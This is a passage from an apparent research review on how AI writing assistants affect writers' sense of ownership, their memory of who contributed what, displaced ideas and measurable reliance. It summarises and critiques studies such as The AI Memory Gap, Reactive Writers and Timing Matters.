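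Some of the strongest complaints about control were about Fabula, which did not originally have a chat interface. It handles a story as one connected plan, so changing one part could change much of the rest. One writer found it impossible to add a character without disturbing the whole plot. Mirowski and colleagues link this behaviour to a loss of agency and name seven participants who experienced it. The writers generally preferred Fabula to a chatbot, but a few missed chat, including one who said "I already know how to think in a chat app". Mirowski and colleagues eventually added a chat panel.

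Writers raised these concerns partly because they were asked about them. Mirowski and colleagues expected worries about agency, ownership and declining skills before the sessions, and they asked the groups directly whether they had concerns about ownership or agency. Such questions often prompt people to think of a concern, so the discussions are better evidence of what writers worry about than of how much they worry. In the survey, experienced writers gave mixed answers on ownership and pride. Creativity Support Index scores were highest among novices and people who had worked in film, and lowest among theatre makers.

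Mirowski et al. also surveyed a much larger group of testers, both colleagues and outside volunteers. Many said Fabula had made them keener to write stories. However, people who sign up to test a writing tool are probably inclined to like it, and the short questionnaire had no questions about reliance or ownership.

### Who gets the credit

People sometimes sign texts that do not feel like theirs. Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) named this behaviour in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*. In July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, they had 30 people each produce four postcards from New York. Participants wrote one themselves, changed up to 30 words of a text by OpenAI's GPT-3 for another, chose a third from three AI texts, and accepted an AI text unchanged for the fourth. They did not chat with the model, and the researchers had generated all the AI texts in advance.

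Participants then moved a slider between "me" and "AI" to show who each text should belong to, who had controlled its content and who had taken the lead. They assigned all three kinds of AI postcard more to the AI than they did the postcard they had written themselves, with no significant differences between the three. They felt more in control when they edited a postcard than when they chose or received one, but editing brought no clear gain in ownership. With only 30 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest gain. Across all the postcards, those who felt more in control also felt somewhat more ownership.

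Next, the participants uploaded the postcards to a website and filled in a blank author field. Only six or seven of the 30 named the AI on each AI postcard. In December 2022, Draxler and colleagues gave 96 other people a finished postcard and a menu of possible authors that included the AI, and 71 of them credited it. When the same people received a postcard supposedly written by a human ghostwriter called Sasha, 79 credited the ghostwriter. The menu probably explains much of the increase in credit for the AI, because it reminded people that they could name it, but the two studies also differed in other ways. How much ownership people felt was only weakly related to whether they credited the AI (a correlation of 0.24, where 1 would be a perfect match), so a byline is a poor measure of ownership.

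These experiments are now mostly of historical interest, because people rarely receive a finished text that they did not ask for. Wei, Subbiah and colleagues took a broader approach in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (August 2026), asking people to describe one recent AI-assisted task that felt like their own and one that did not. They received 64 usable responses. The sample leaned heavily towards highly educated people who use AI a lot, and few of the tasks involved fiction.

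People's sense of ownership depended most on who had led the process. One respondent who had only approved the AI's work explained, "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge." People kept their sense of ownership when they went back and forth with the AI, rewrote its text or rejected it. A bad draft helped some people, because working out what was wrong with it showed them what they wanted. *Optimized but Unowned* cites a related finding about fiction from Joshi and Vogel (2025), that people who wrote longer prompts felt more ownership of the stories.

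People could need AI for a task and still feel that the work was theirs. When a task felt like their own, 42% of respondents said they could definitely have done it without AI, compared with 63% when it did not. Two respondents who couldn't draw had wanted to make children's books or graphic novels, and were delighted to see their stories illustrated. A beginner who finishes his first story only because an assistant helped might feel the same. But respondents chose the examples themselves, and the tasks that didn't feel like theirs were often chores such as routine emails, so the comparison partly reflects how much people cared about the task to begin with.

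Wei and colleagues also found that willingness to disclose AI use is separate from pride in the work. In 2022, most people put their names on postcards that felt like the AI's. Some of the 2026 respondents considered the work their own but hesitated to mention the AI, because they expected others to assume it had done everything.

The studies disagree on whether tailoring the AI affects the writer's sense of ownership. Draxler and colleagues trained GPT-3 on the writing of half their participants and only pretended to do so for the rest. They found no difference in ownership, but the evidence was weak, since their data favoured "no difference" over "some difference" by a factor of only 2.4. *Who Owns the Text?* found that tailoring increased ownership. It had a larger sample, and its participants requested single sentences, so this later result is probably the better guide to how people write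 now.

### Whether writers know how much they relied

When a writer says how much of a story is hers, she relies on her memory of who contributed what. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) tested this source memory, which is the ability to remember where an idea or sentence came from, as distinct from remembering the idea itself.

The 184 participants came up with five ideas for each of eight problems, writing each idea as a few keywords. They worked alone on half of the problems, and for the other half they had to paste in ideas from a chatbot next to the page. They then expanded each of the 40 ideas into a sentence, again using the chatbot half of the time. In this 2×2 design, every participant experienced all four combinations of producing ideas and sentences with or without AI. Fewer than one in ten guessed beforehand that they would be tested on their memory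 of this work.

About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each sentence they recognised, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and then answered the same question about the wording. The table shows a statistical model's estimates of how often they were right.

| Idea came from | Sentence came from | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
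|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

Zindulka and colleagues report the differences as changes in odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. When people had done everything themselves, their odds of correctly identifying the source of an idea were about 12 to 1. The odds were 95% lower, about 0.6 to 1, when people had put an AI idea into their own words, and 86% lower when the AI had worded a person's own idea. For the source of the sentence, the odds in these two cases were 65% and 63% lower.

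An accuracy of 37.7% is below the 50% expected from guessing. People usually claimed the AI's idea as their own when they had written the sentence themselves. They also credited the AI with about a third of their own ideas when it had done the wording. A simple explanation is that people assume an idea came from whoever wrote the sentence. The test may have encouraged this assumption, because it showed them the sentences but not the original keywords.

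A further analysis separated real memories from correct guesses. When participants recognised an item, they remembered who came up with the idea 39% of the time and who wrote the sentence 62% of the time. When they guessed, they tended to credit themselves with the idea and the AI with the sentence.

Participants also overestimated their accuracy, by an average of 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. The problem was worst when they had put an AI idea into their own words. In those cases, their average confidence about the idea's source was 80 out of 100, and they were no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

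A writer who takes every idea from an assistant and rewrites it in their own words may sincerely believe a week later that the plot was theirs. They might then give a high ownership rating because they have forgotten how much they relied on the assistant.

However, participants in the experiment worked on practical problems, such as reducing plastic waste in the oceans or protecting a company's employees from phishing emails, rather than on stories. They produced 40 ideas in a session that took about 75 minutes on average, and they had no particular reason to care about any of them. A hobbyist who asks for a frightening character, such as a mechanic, and then spends a month writing about her may remember where the character came from, or may revise her so often that they forget. The hobbyist can also reread the chat history, which the participants could not do.

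The delay between writing and answering also matters. Sood and colleagues' participants and the writers in the Fabula sessions answered soon after working, when their memories were presumably fresh, so a memory gap that appears after a week does not discredit their answers. Forgetting also cannot explain the ghostwriter effect in the postcard studies, where people signed the texts almost immediately. Forgetting is a bigger problem for surveys about past work or general habits. In Bernoff's survey of fiction authors, most AI users said that they brainstormed with AI, and few published its text without significant editing. Many of them probably put AI ideas into their own words, which is the situation where Zindulka and colleagues' participants were worst at telling whose ideas they had used.

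## Displaced ideation: when the assistant's ideas come first

Displaced ideation means that a writer does not produce ideas she would have produced unaided, because the assistant's ideas came first. Suppose the hobbyist with the bus depot had thought about her night mechanic for ten minutes before asking the assistant. She might have come up with a woman who keeps a canary in her toolbox and refuses to repair one particular bus. Instead she asked first and continued from the assistant's woman with the grey braid. The canary and the bus are displaced ideas that she never had, whereas a writer who forgets that an idea came from the assistant has at least seen it.

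### Added ideas, copying and fixation

An assistant can also add ideas. If the hobbyist already had the canary and then took the humming from the assistant, her mechanic gained a trait without losing one. Even a poor suggestion can lead to a new idea. *How Problematic Writer-AI Interactions (Rather than Problematic AI) Hinder Writers' Idea Generation* (Umarova, Wise and colleagues, 2025) describes a student who was writing about climate change when an autocomplete system proposed an awkward sentence about road networks. The student wondered what the sentence meant, looked up how city planning affects the climate and took the essay in that direction. The suggestion may also have displaced an idea, since the student might otherwise have written about, say, farming.

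Copying is easier to see than displacement, but either can happen without the other, so counting shared words cannot measure displacement. If the hobbyist thinks of the canary but prefers the assistant's paragraph and pastes it in, she has copied a lot, but nothing was displaced because she had her own idea and turned it down. A good deal is displaced if she never thinks of the canary and describes the woman with the braid instead, even if she does so entirely in her own words.

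Fixation is a tendency to keep returning to the features of an example. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) attributes this to memory, because an example makes its surface features easy to recall, so they turn up too often when people search for their own ideas. If the hobbyist dislikes the assistant's mechanic and tries to invent a completely different one, but still gives him a grey beard, a missing finger and a habit of whistling, she is fixated. Fixation is one cause of displaced ideation. A simpler one is that she stops looking because the assistant's answer is good enough.

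According to *Innovating with Generative AI*, design contests produce better work on average, but much less original work, when entrants can see the leading entries.

Experiments on AI and fixation among designers have had conflicting results. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) contrasts two of them. Hou and colleagues (2025) found that generative AI improved designers' creative performance while they were looking for ideas, apparently by reducing fixation. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues (2024) found that AI-generated images increased fixation, and that people who used them had fewer, less varied and less original ideas. Some of the fixation shifted from the examples they had first seen to the AI's images. Neither study shows the same person gaining some ideas and losing others in a single session, though that is probably what usually happens.

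### Looking for ideas that nobody wrote down

A displaced idea leaves no trace in the story or the chat log, and the hobbyist can't report the canary because she never thought of it. Researchers could ask her to write down her ideas before she opens the assistant, but then she would think of the canary herself, and there would be no displacement to record.

Researchers have to infer displaced ideation from an experiment, using the ideas of people who write without an assistant to estimate roughly what the others would have come up with. This works for groups, but it cannot show which idea a particular writer lost, or whether she had the idea and left it out.

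Sometimes the assistant also proposes an idea the writer was about to have. One participant in the timing experiment described below said that most of the AI's ideas "were similar to ideas I was already thinking of". The text is no worse for this, but the writer can no longer be sure that she would have had the idea on her own.

### From producing ideas to judging them

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how this happens, though its evidence comes from opinion essays written with inline suggestions, not from fiction or chat. Participants wrote about whether social media is good or bad for society, on a page that looked like a Reddit discussion. When they stopped typing for about two seconds, a model based on GPT-3 proposed text at the cursor. The researchers had the model suggest text in favour of social media to some participants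 and text against it to others.

Nineteen people wrote an essay and were interviewed immediately afterwards. The interviewer replayed each session, paused it when a suggestion appeared, and asked what the person had been thinking and planning to write. The replay makes these accounts more reliable than memory alone, although people may still report a clearer plan than they had.

Many participants began with ideas of their own. One remembered making friends during the pandemic, and another thought of his wife losing friends over political arguments online. When the suggestions appeared, they started reading. "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading," one said. They mostly considered whether they agreed with the suggestion, which took less effort than coming up with a point. If they agreed, or at least did not object, they tended to accept it and then adjust the wording or add an example from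 their own lives. Bhat and colleagues call this "reactive writing" because writers end up using their own experience to elaborate someone else's point.

One participant, P15, had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong". The essay largely omits the benefits, and P15 may never have worked out what to say about them. For P16, similar suggestions added ideas: P16 said that misinformation and hate speech would not have come to mind otherwise. Two participants disagreed with the suggestions and wrote counterarguments, so even rejected suggestions influenced what they wrote about. P6, a trained writer, tried to type fast enough to keep suggestions from appearing.

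#### What the logs add

Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 sessions from an earlier experiment with a similar set-up. People wrote without AI in 462 sessions. In the rest, they had an assistant that produced text either positive about social media (423 sessions) or critical of it (406).

People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner. Suggestions were on their screens for roughly 110 seconds of a session lasting about 250 seconds. Bhat and colleagues applied the same two-second rule to the people without AI and calculated that suggestions would have been visible for only 72 seconds. The assisted writers therefore paused longer, presumably because they were reading the suggestions.

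The researchers then sorted the suggestions and essays into 20 topics, such as loneliness or keeping in touch with family. When a participant had seen at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in the essay were 3.97 times as high. Some of this increase is automatic, because accepting a sentence about loneliness adds that topic to the essay. So Bhat and colleagues removed the accepted text and looked only at what people had typed themselves. The odds were still 1.65 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.50 to 1.82). If 20% of people would write about a topic without seeing a suggestion on it, multiplying the odds by 1.65 raises that to about 29%, and by 3.97 to about 50%.

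These figures probably overstate the suggestions' influence, because the model based its suggestions on the text so far. Someone who has just typed a sentence about loneliness will tend to see suggestions about loneliness, but would probably have stayed on that subject anyway. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is not strictly causal.

The comparison between groups avoids this problem, because the assistant's stance did not depend on what anyone had planned to write. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people without AI, and people with the positive one wrote more about global connections. Topics were measured as shares of the text, so more space for the suggested topics meant less for others. In a plot of all the sentences by meaning, the assisted essays also appear to cover a narrower range than the unaided ones, though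 this is a visual impression and not a statistical test. These group differences are the study's best evidence of displacement, but the typical assisted essay was only 112 words long, so some writers may have had other ideas and no room for them.

#### Feeling in control

Participants were confident that they had been in charge because they could reject any suggestion and change any sentence later. P7 had rejected some suggestions and so denied being influenced. P2 noticed that the essay had moved away from a neutral position but was comfortable with that because they could have moved it back.

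The participants were right that they could refuse the model's ideas, but they did not control which ideas it showed them. A person who approves each point separately can still end up with an essay whose subjects came from the model.

### Asking first or thinking first

If early suggestions displace people's own ideas, people should do better when they think alone first. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Matters*, tested this by asking 60 people to list reasons supporting a health claim, either that daytime sleepiness increases the risk of certain illnesses or that urine makes a jellyfish sting worse. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and the other half had to write at least three ideas of their own first. Both groups typed prompts into a box or chose ready-made ones, which asked for four ideas at a time. This setup is closer to chat than inline suggestions are, but the task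 was not fiction.

| | GPT-4 from the start | Own ideas first | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of ideas | 3.87 | 5.57 | 0.063 |
| Similarity to GPT-4's ideas | 0.899 | 0.648 | 0.006 |
| Creative self-efficacy (1–7) | 4.63 | 5.30 | 0.018 |
| Autonomy (1–7) | 3.42 | 4.40 | 0.007 |
| Ownership (1–7) | 3.97 | 4.99 | 0.001 |

Creative self-efficacy, a person's confidence in their ability to produce creative work, fell from 5.09 to 4.63 during the task among those who used GPT-4 from the start. It hardly changed among those who thought on their own before using it. One person in the early-use group said that the AI's speed "devalues the time that goes into my own thought process".

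The difference in the number of ideas is not statistically significant. The averages and their spread are compatible with anything from no difference to about 3.5 extra ideas for the people who thought first. That group also spent longer on the task, an average of 711 seconds compared with 575, which could account for some of their extra ideas. The variety of ideas on each person's list did not differ significantly between the groups either (p = 0.189). Because everyone used GPT-4 at some point, the experiment cannot show that either group had fewer ideas than people working alone.

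The paper reports a t statistic of 4.778 for the difference in similarity, but dividing the difference between the averages (0.251) by its standard error (0.087) gives about 2.9. That value matches the published p-value of 0.006 and effect size of 0.75, so 4.778 appears to be a misprint that does not affect the result.

The meaning of the result is less clear. People who thought first wrote at least three ideas before seeing any from GPT-4, so their lists were almost bound to be less similar to its suggestions unless they deleted those ideas. The score also depends on how many suggestions a person requested. Qin and colleagues compared each idea with every suggestion and combined the results by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. An idea that overlaps by 0.3 with each of four suggestions scores 0.6, while the same overlap with nine suggestions scores 0.9. If the early group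 asked for more suggestions, which seems likely, its score would be higher even if GPT-4 had no greater influence on any single idea.

The differences in autonomy and ownership are more convincing, though the people who thought first had good reason to feel that the list was theirs. Qin and colleagues propose that thinking first increases autonomy, which in turn increases ownership, then confidence, and finally the number of ideas. But participants gave these ratings after the task, and someone who had just written ten ideas would naturally feel more confident.

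*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) lists this experiment as evidence that late access is better for creative writing. The task involved giving reasons why jellyfish stings respond badly to urine, which is quite different from writing a story, so the experiment is weaker evidence about creative writing than the paper suggests.

#### When early access helped

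A larger experiment found that early access was better. In *Too Late to Prune*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked 148 three-person teams to design a product. The teams had 15 minutes to look for ideas, 15 to select and develop the best, and 10 to review the result. Some could use a language model only in the first stage, and others only in the second.

Teams that had the model while searching for ideas collected about 20 distinct ideas, five times as many as teams without it, then narrowed them to fewer than three proposals. Experts rated these proposals as more creative than those from teams without AI (g = 0.83, an effect size similar to Cohen's d) and from teams that got the model later (g = 0.62). Teams that got the model later produced more proposals but showed no detectable gain in creativity.

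"Late" means different things in the two experiments. Qin and colleagues gave participants GPT-4 after they had thought alone but before they had settled on anything. Huang and colleagues gave their late teams the model when the teams were supposed to be choosing. Huang and colleagues argue that the AI's ideas need to arrive early enough for people to compare them with others and discard most of them. The hobbyist would follow this advice by asking for ten mechanics and rejecting nine, though people often don't do this when the first one is usable.

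The model's ideas can displace a team's own even when the total number of ideas grows. A team with twenty ideas, many of them from the model, might have contributed fewer than the four it would have produced alone. But the teams produced better-rated work, and it is hard to see what they should regret unless they wanted the ideas to be theirs.

The late teams came up with their own ideas before using AI, but then largely abandoned them. Only 5% of the text they submitted existed before the selection stage began, compared with 22% for teams without AI. They also had an incentive to add new proposals, because they had been told that quantity would count.

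### Experiments with stories

Jo and Raghavan's experiment with short stories comes closest to the hobbyist's situation, because participants who had a chat assistant could use it however they liked. Everyone first had up to five minutes to plan the story without AI, but 91% of those with the assistant later asked it for at least one complete draft.

The assistant's first drafts were strikingly alike, and many began with a character waking up. On measures of meaning and style, they were on average 43% more similar to one another than the stories participants submitted, so participants had departed considerably from the drafts. The submitted stories were still more alike than those written without the assistant, but their wording was barely more similar, so Jo and Raghavan concluded that the remaining similarity was in narrative structure and style.

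Similarity between different people's stories is indirect evidence of displacement. If writers who plan under the same conditions produce more similar stories after using the same assistant, they have probably left out some ideas they would otherwise have used. People who kept little of the assistant's text wrote stories about as varied as those written without an assistant. However, they chose to keep little, and may have had the firmest ideas to begin with. Comparing each person's plan with the finished story would show which planned ideas they kept.

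#### Writing from an AI's plan

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, separated planning from writing. They passed each story along a chain in which one contributor wrote a plan, another wrote the story, and others reviewed and revised it twice. The contributors were 333 people and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, in different combinations, working one after another without any chat. For each prompt, the researchers measured diversity as the average difference in meaning between the stories, so a higher number means more varied stories.

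The final stories had a diversity score of 0.358 when a person wrote the plan and the model did everything else, and 0.278 when the model wrote the plan, a person wrote the story from it and the model revised it. Readers' creativity ratings did not differ significantly between the two conditions. Li and colleagues suggest that the AI's plan anchored the writers, but the first drafts did not differ reliably in diversity (p = 0.35), and the gap appeared only during the model's revision.

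Comparing only the drafts that people wrote themselves is more informative. Based on the published figures, drafts that people wrote from an AI's plan had a diversity of about 0.35. In chains with no AI, where people wrote from another person's plan, diversity averaged 0.53, and the first drafts were more varied than the later versions. So people wrote much more similar stories when a model had done the planning. This is the clearest sign of displaced ideas in fiction, although the researchers recruited people separately for each condition. They also told the writers to base their stories on the plan, whereas a hobbyist who asks an AI for a plot can ignore it.

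Other people had the opposite job of revising stories that the model had planned and drafted. They removed or transformed parts of the plot, and diversity rose from about 0.17 to 0.40. People can therefore still have other ideas after reading a complete AI story, at least when asked to change it.

Readers often preferred the AI's work, giving stories written entirely by the model an average of 5.10 for creativity on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.35 for stories written entirely by people. Li and colleagues also cite an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024), in which AI-generated story ideas led to stories that were rated more creative on average but were more alike. Someone who wants a better-rated story could reasonably accept that similarity.

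#### Displacing the obvious

In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) asked people to write stories of three to five sentences containing three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". In one condition, people got ideas from a model and could replace them with new ones at any time, but wrote the stories themselves. These stories were slightly less varied than those written without AI.

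The same arrangement had the opposite effect when people had to explain strange events, such as stars vanishing one by one from the night sky. Their explanations were more varied with the AI's ideas than without them, possibly because people working alone often reach for the same few explanations, such as aliens or a large cloud. If the model displaces ideas that everyone has, losing them may be an improvement, and a writer's first idea for a frightening mechanic may well be a cliché too.

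Nguyen and colleagues also found more variety when people wrote from the AI's ideas than when the AI wrote from people's ideas. Li and colleagues' final stories, by contrast, were more varied when a person did the planning, but the model revised both kinds of story at the end. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, the people who received ideas also wrote the final text. Both studies measured similarity with embeddings, which respond to wording as well as ideas, so the results may reflect who wrote the last version as much as who had the ideas.

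### What applies to stories written in chat

The most readily applicable finding is that a suggestion can determine what people write about even when they type every word themselves. This effect appears in the self-written parts of the opinion essays and in the drafts based on an AI's plan, and it does not depend on where the suggestion appears on the screen. Chat could make it stronger, since a reply usually contains a finished character or scene, while an inline suggestion offers a sentence. The heavily revised stories suggest that people can overcome the effect.

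The interruptions are specific to inline suggestions. Bhat and colleagues' participants lost their train of thought because text appeared whenever they paused, and the researchers warn that their set-up may overstate the problem compared with planning in chat. In chat, the hobbyist can spend an hour developing her mechanic before she asks for help, so any displacement depends largely on when she asks and what she asks for. Asking "What does my mechanic look like?" leaves all the invention to the model, while asking why the mechanic keeps a canary and won't touch the number 12 bus leaves it much less to invent.

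A story assistant also differs from Bhat and colleagues' model in that it doesn't favor one side. But it tends to repeat certain choices, such as opening with a character who wakes up, and writers who haven't yet decided how to begin are most likely to adopt them.

Qin and colleagues' results on ownership and autonomy probably hold for chat, because their participants also wrote prompts and read replies. The effect could be much larger or smaller for a story someone has wanted to write for years. Qin and colleagues' experiment gives no good reason to expect fewer ideas from people who ask the assistant first, and Huang and colleagues' teams had far more. The finding about control should also apply to chat. A chat user who rejects five mechanics and picks the sixth has good reason to feel in charge of the choice, even though the model suggested all six.

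None of these experiments randomly assigned people writing stories with a chat assistant to think either before or after its first reply. Jo and Raghavan's set-up could test this with a small change. Half of the writers would get their five minutes of planning before they could open the assistant, and the other half would get the same five minutes after reading its first suggestion. Readers who did not know which group had written which plans could then compare the two sets and list the ideas that appeared only among the writers who planned first.

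## Traces of reliance in the text and in the log

Pasted paragraphs, borrowed phrases and typed requests leave traces, but displaced ideas do not. Researchers use these traces to check what writers did without relying on what they remember or will admit to. The traces show adoption, but researchers must judge separately whether the writer adopted too much. The traces also show borrowed wording much better than borrowed ideas.

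### Pasted text

The simplest measure is the share of the finished text that the writer pasted from the assistant. In *An Empirical Study to Understand How Students Use ChatGPT for Writing Essays*, 77 college students wrote an essay about automation, using a question from a college admissions test. They worked in a text editor and could use an in-house version of ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, in a separate tab. The researchers recorded every keystroke, paste and message. Fifteen students submitted essays made up entirely of ChatGPT's text, and six never asked it anything.

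This measure misses whatever the writer retypes from the assistant's replies. If the hobbyist with the bus depot reads a paragraph about her mechanic and retypes it word for word, the log records the words as hers. The researchers acknowledge that they could not tell whether the words a student typed were the student's own or came from a reply.

The measure can also overstate the assistant's contribution. One student, P74, sent 11 queries and submitted a 641-word essay, 87.1% of which came from ChatGPT. But P74 had supplied an argument about jobs that don't require human intelligence, objected that the draft lacked its own perspective and rejected a conclusion as "a bit too whimsical". Some of the pasted text therefore expressed ideas that P74 had typed into the chat. The researchers call this way of working "vibe writing", after vibe coding, in which a programmer steers an AI that writes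 the code. In a simpler case, the hobbyist writes a paragraph herself, asks the assistant to fix the commas and pastes the corrected version back, and the whole paragraph counts as the assistant's.

### Requests in the chat log

A person's requests show which parts of the writing they tried to hand over. The same researchers sorted 320 of the students' messages using the Flower and Hayes model, adding a category for requests that covered planning, translating and reviewing at once.

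| Type of request | Messages | Students | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 79 | 35 | Give reasons why automation is good for society |
| Translating | 22 | 10 | Finish a sentence the student has started |
| Reviewing | 82 | 34 | Check the grammar and spelling |
| All three | 137 | 42 | Write the essay |

Twenty students asked for a complete essay, often in their first message and usually by pasting in the assignment with little added. Other students did the writing themselves but relied on ChatGPT for ideas. One sent it a question copied from the assignment, about what we lose when machines replace people, and ChatGPT could then supply the opinion that the student had been asked to give.

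Students rarely asked the assistant to put an existing idea into words. The researchers suggest that creative writers might do so more often, because they care more about originality than students in an online study. The students had little at stake, only a one-in-five chance of winning a $10 gift card, which may partly explain why so many asked for a whole essay. The proportions are a poor guide to what people ask for when they write stories.

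A request also doesn't show what the writer did with the reply. P17 asked for a whole essay, pasted none of it and almost immediately began typing something different. At some point, seven other students asked only for ideas or information and then pasted the reply into their essays. P17 therefore appears to have delegated everything if researchers count requests, but to have written independently if they count pasted words. Neither count shows whether P17 took the argument from ChatGPT's essay.

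### Edits to the assistant's text

Some researchers track suggestions after they enter the document. *Ai.llude* (Zhou and Sterman, 2024) did so with 27 creative writers, who wrote stories in an editor with inline suggestions from GPT-3.5. Writers could request a fluent continuation of their text or a string of four unrelated fragments, including a plot turn and a setting detail. Zhou and Sterman designed the fragments so that writers would have to rewrite any they kept.

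Studies have measured how much of the AI's text remained, how similar the edited version was to the original in embeddings, and how many edits the writer made. These measures can conflict, and they can miss how much the writer changed the story. Suppose the assistant inserts "She trusted the ghost" and the writer adds the word "never". All of the assistant's words remain, the writer has made only one small edit, and the two sentences probably have similar embeddings, but the edit reverses the meaning and changes the story. The writer could also spend an hour polishing the assistant's description of a character, making dozens of edits without changing who the character is.

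Writers kept less of the fragments than of the fluent text. They also used the fragments to brainstorm, sometimes without keeping any of the suggested words in the story. In those cases, the assistant influenced the story even though a count of its remaining words would be zero.

The number of edits may not show how much a writer has made the text her own. Zhou and Sterman cite an earlier study by Lee and colleagues that found only a weak and statistically insignificant relation between edits and ownership. But the study counted edits to the whole document, including the parts people had written themselves.

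### Word overlap and the counterfactual baseline

Comparing the finished text with the assistant's output can reveal borrowed wording even if the writer typed every word. A common measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words the two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. It ranges from 0 (no shared words) to 1 (identical vocabulary).

Suppose the assistant writes "The mechanic hummed while she fixed the old bus", and the hobbyist reads this and writes "She hummed an old tune under the bus". Each sentence has eight different words, counting "the" once. They share five of them ("the", "hummed", "she", "old" and "bus"). Together they contain 8 + 8 − 5 = 11 different words, so the Jaccard similarity is 5/11, or about 0.45.

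But anyone writing about a mechanic in a bus depot will probably use some of these words. Suppose another writer, who never saw the assistant's sentence, writes "The woman under the bus was whistling an old song". The two sentences contain 14 different words and share three of them, so the score is 0.21. This is a counterfactual baseline, the similarity to the assistant's text in writing by people who never saw it. Subtracting it from the hobbyist's score leaves 0.24, which is a better estimate of the assistant's influence than 0.45. A real study would average the baseline over many unaided writers, because any one of them might happen to write almost the same sentence as the assistant.

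The hobbyist could also have borrowed the idea of the humming from the assistant's sentence and written "A tune drifted up from beneath the engine". The two sentences share only the word "the", so hers scores 1/15, or 0.07, well below the score of someone who never saw the assistant's sentence.

### One experiment with four measures

Welzel and Vincent combined word overlap with three other measures, reasoning that an assistant can affect vocabulary, structure, meaning and tone separately. Their 47 participants read O. Henry's short story "After Twenty Years", in which Bob waits for his friend Jimmy, a policeman who realises that Bob is a wanted man. In the analytical task, participants judged whether Bob had been wise to wait. In the creative task, they rewrote the final scene from Jimmy's point of view. Each person saw an AI text for one task and worked without one on the other, and the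 researchers varied the order.

To measure structure, the researchers reduced each word to its dictionary form, labelled its part of speech, and compared the weighted lists of labelled words. They call the result structural alignment, but it depends on shared vocabulary, so two scenes with the same events in the same order would score low if they used different words.

The researchers used embeddings to measure similarity in meaning on a scale from −1 to 1. Embeddings can detect a paraphrase, but texts about the same story have similar embeddings even when neither paraphrases the other, so even the unaided answers scored 0.64 on average.

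To measure sentiment, they had a program label the sentences as positive, negative or neutral and checked how closely the labels in the two texts matched. This can pick up a borrowed tone, but it is likely to miss a mood that depends on events in the story, such as the menace in "She locked the depot door from the outside", which contains no obviously negative word.

For the baseline, Welzel and Vincent compared the unaided answers with the same AI text that the other participants had seen.

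| Task | Measure | Without AI | With AI | d | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical | Shared words (Jaccard) | 0.104 | 0.128 | 0.90 | 0.003 |
| Analytical | Structure | 0.035 | 0.061 | 0.69 | 0.022 |
| Analytical | Meaning | 0.670 | 0.707 | 0.34 | 0.257 |
| Analytical | Sentiment | 0.070 | 0.147 | 0.95 | 0.002 |
| Creative | Shared words (Jaccard) | 0.082 | 0.087 | 0.16 | 0.582 |
| Creative | Structure | 0.015 | 0.021 | 0.25 | 0.393 |
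| Creative | Meaning | 0.615 | 0.643 | 0.45 | 0.129 |
| Creative | Sentiment | 0.011 | 0.036 | 0.70 | 0.021 |

In the analytical task, people who saw the AI text clearly adopted some of it, but they didn't copy a great deal. The effect sizes are large because unaided writers differed little from one another. Two texts with 100 distinct words each would share about 19 words at a Jaccard score of 0.104 and about 23 at 0.128.

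In the creative task, only the sentiment match increased significantly, from 0.011 to 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is weak evidence on its own, because it is one of eight comparisons in the table. A common correction for multiple comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.006, and only the word overlap and sentiment results in the analytical task meet that threshold. Welzel and Vincent describe their tests as exploratory and did not rely on a strict cut-off.

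#### Why the tasks cannot be compared

The AI text for the analytical task was a complete answer, while the text for the creative task was a list of five bullet points and a sentence about what to focus on. As Welzel and Vincent acknowledge, the difference in adoption shown in the table could come from the task, the form of help or both. The experiment therefore can't show that an assistant influences fiction less than analysis.

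The bullet points would also have been hard to detect in a story. They contain only about 40 different words, and several are labels such as "recognition" and "resolution", which a writer would rarely put in a scene. A scene with 200 different words could score no more than about 0.2 for word overlap even if it included every word of the outline. A writer could follow the outline exactly, with Jimmy arriving, recognising Bob, feeling torn and choosing duty, and barely raise the score.

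The measure of meaning should be better at detecting this kind of influence. It rose slightly more in the creative task (d = 0.45) than in the analytical one (d = 0.34), but neither increase is statistically significant. With only about 23 people in each group, the experiment would miss a true effect of 0.45 roughly two times in three, so the result for fiction is unclear rather than negative.

Participants also reported more effort in the creative task when they had the AI's outline, an average rating of 5.74, against 4.92 without it (p = 0.040). Fitting a scene to somebody else's outline may well be harder than just writing it. But this was the only significant result among 14 comparisons of workload ratings. If those comparisons were independent, there would be about an even chance of at least one significant result even if the AI made no difference.

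#### A baseline for conversations

The AI text in this experiment was fixed in advance, and participants couldn't reply to it, ask for another version or mention their own ideas. The baseline was easy to calculate because all the unaided answers could be compared with the same text. In a real chat, everyone gets different replies, and the replies repeat what the user has typed. If the hobbyist tells the assistant that her mechanic keeps a canary, both the reply and her story will mention the canary, and a simple overlap score would count her own idea as one she adopted from the assistant.

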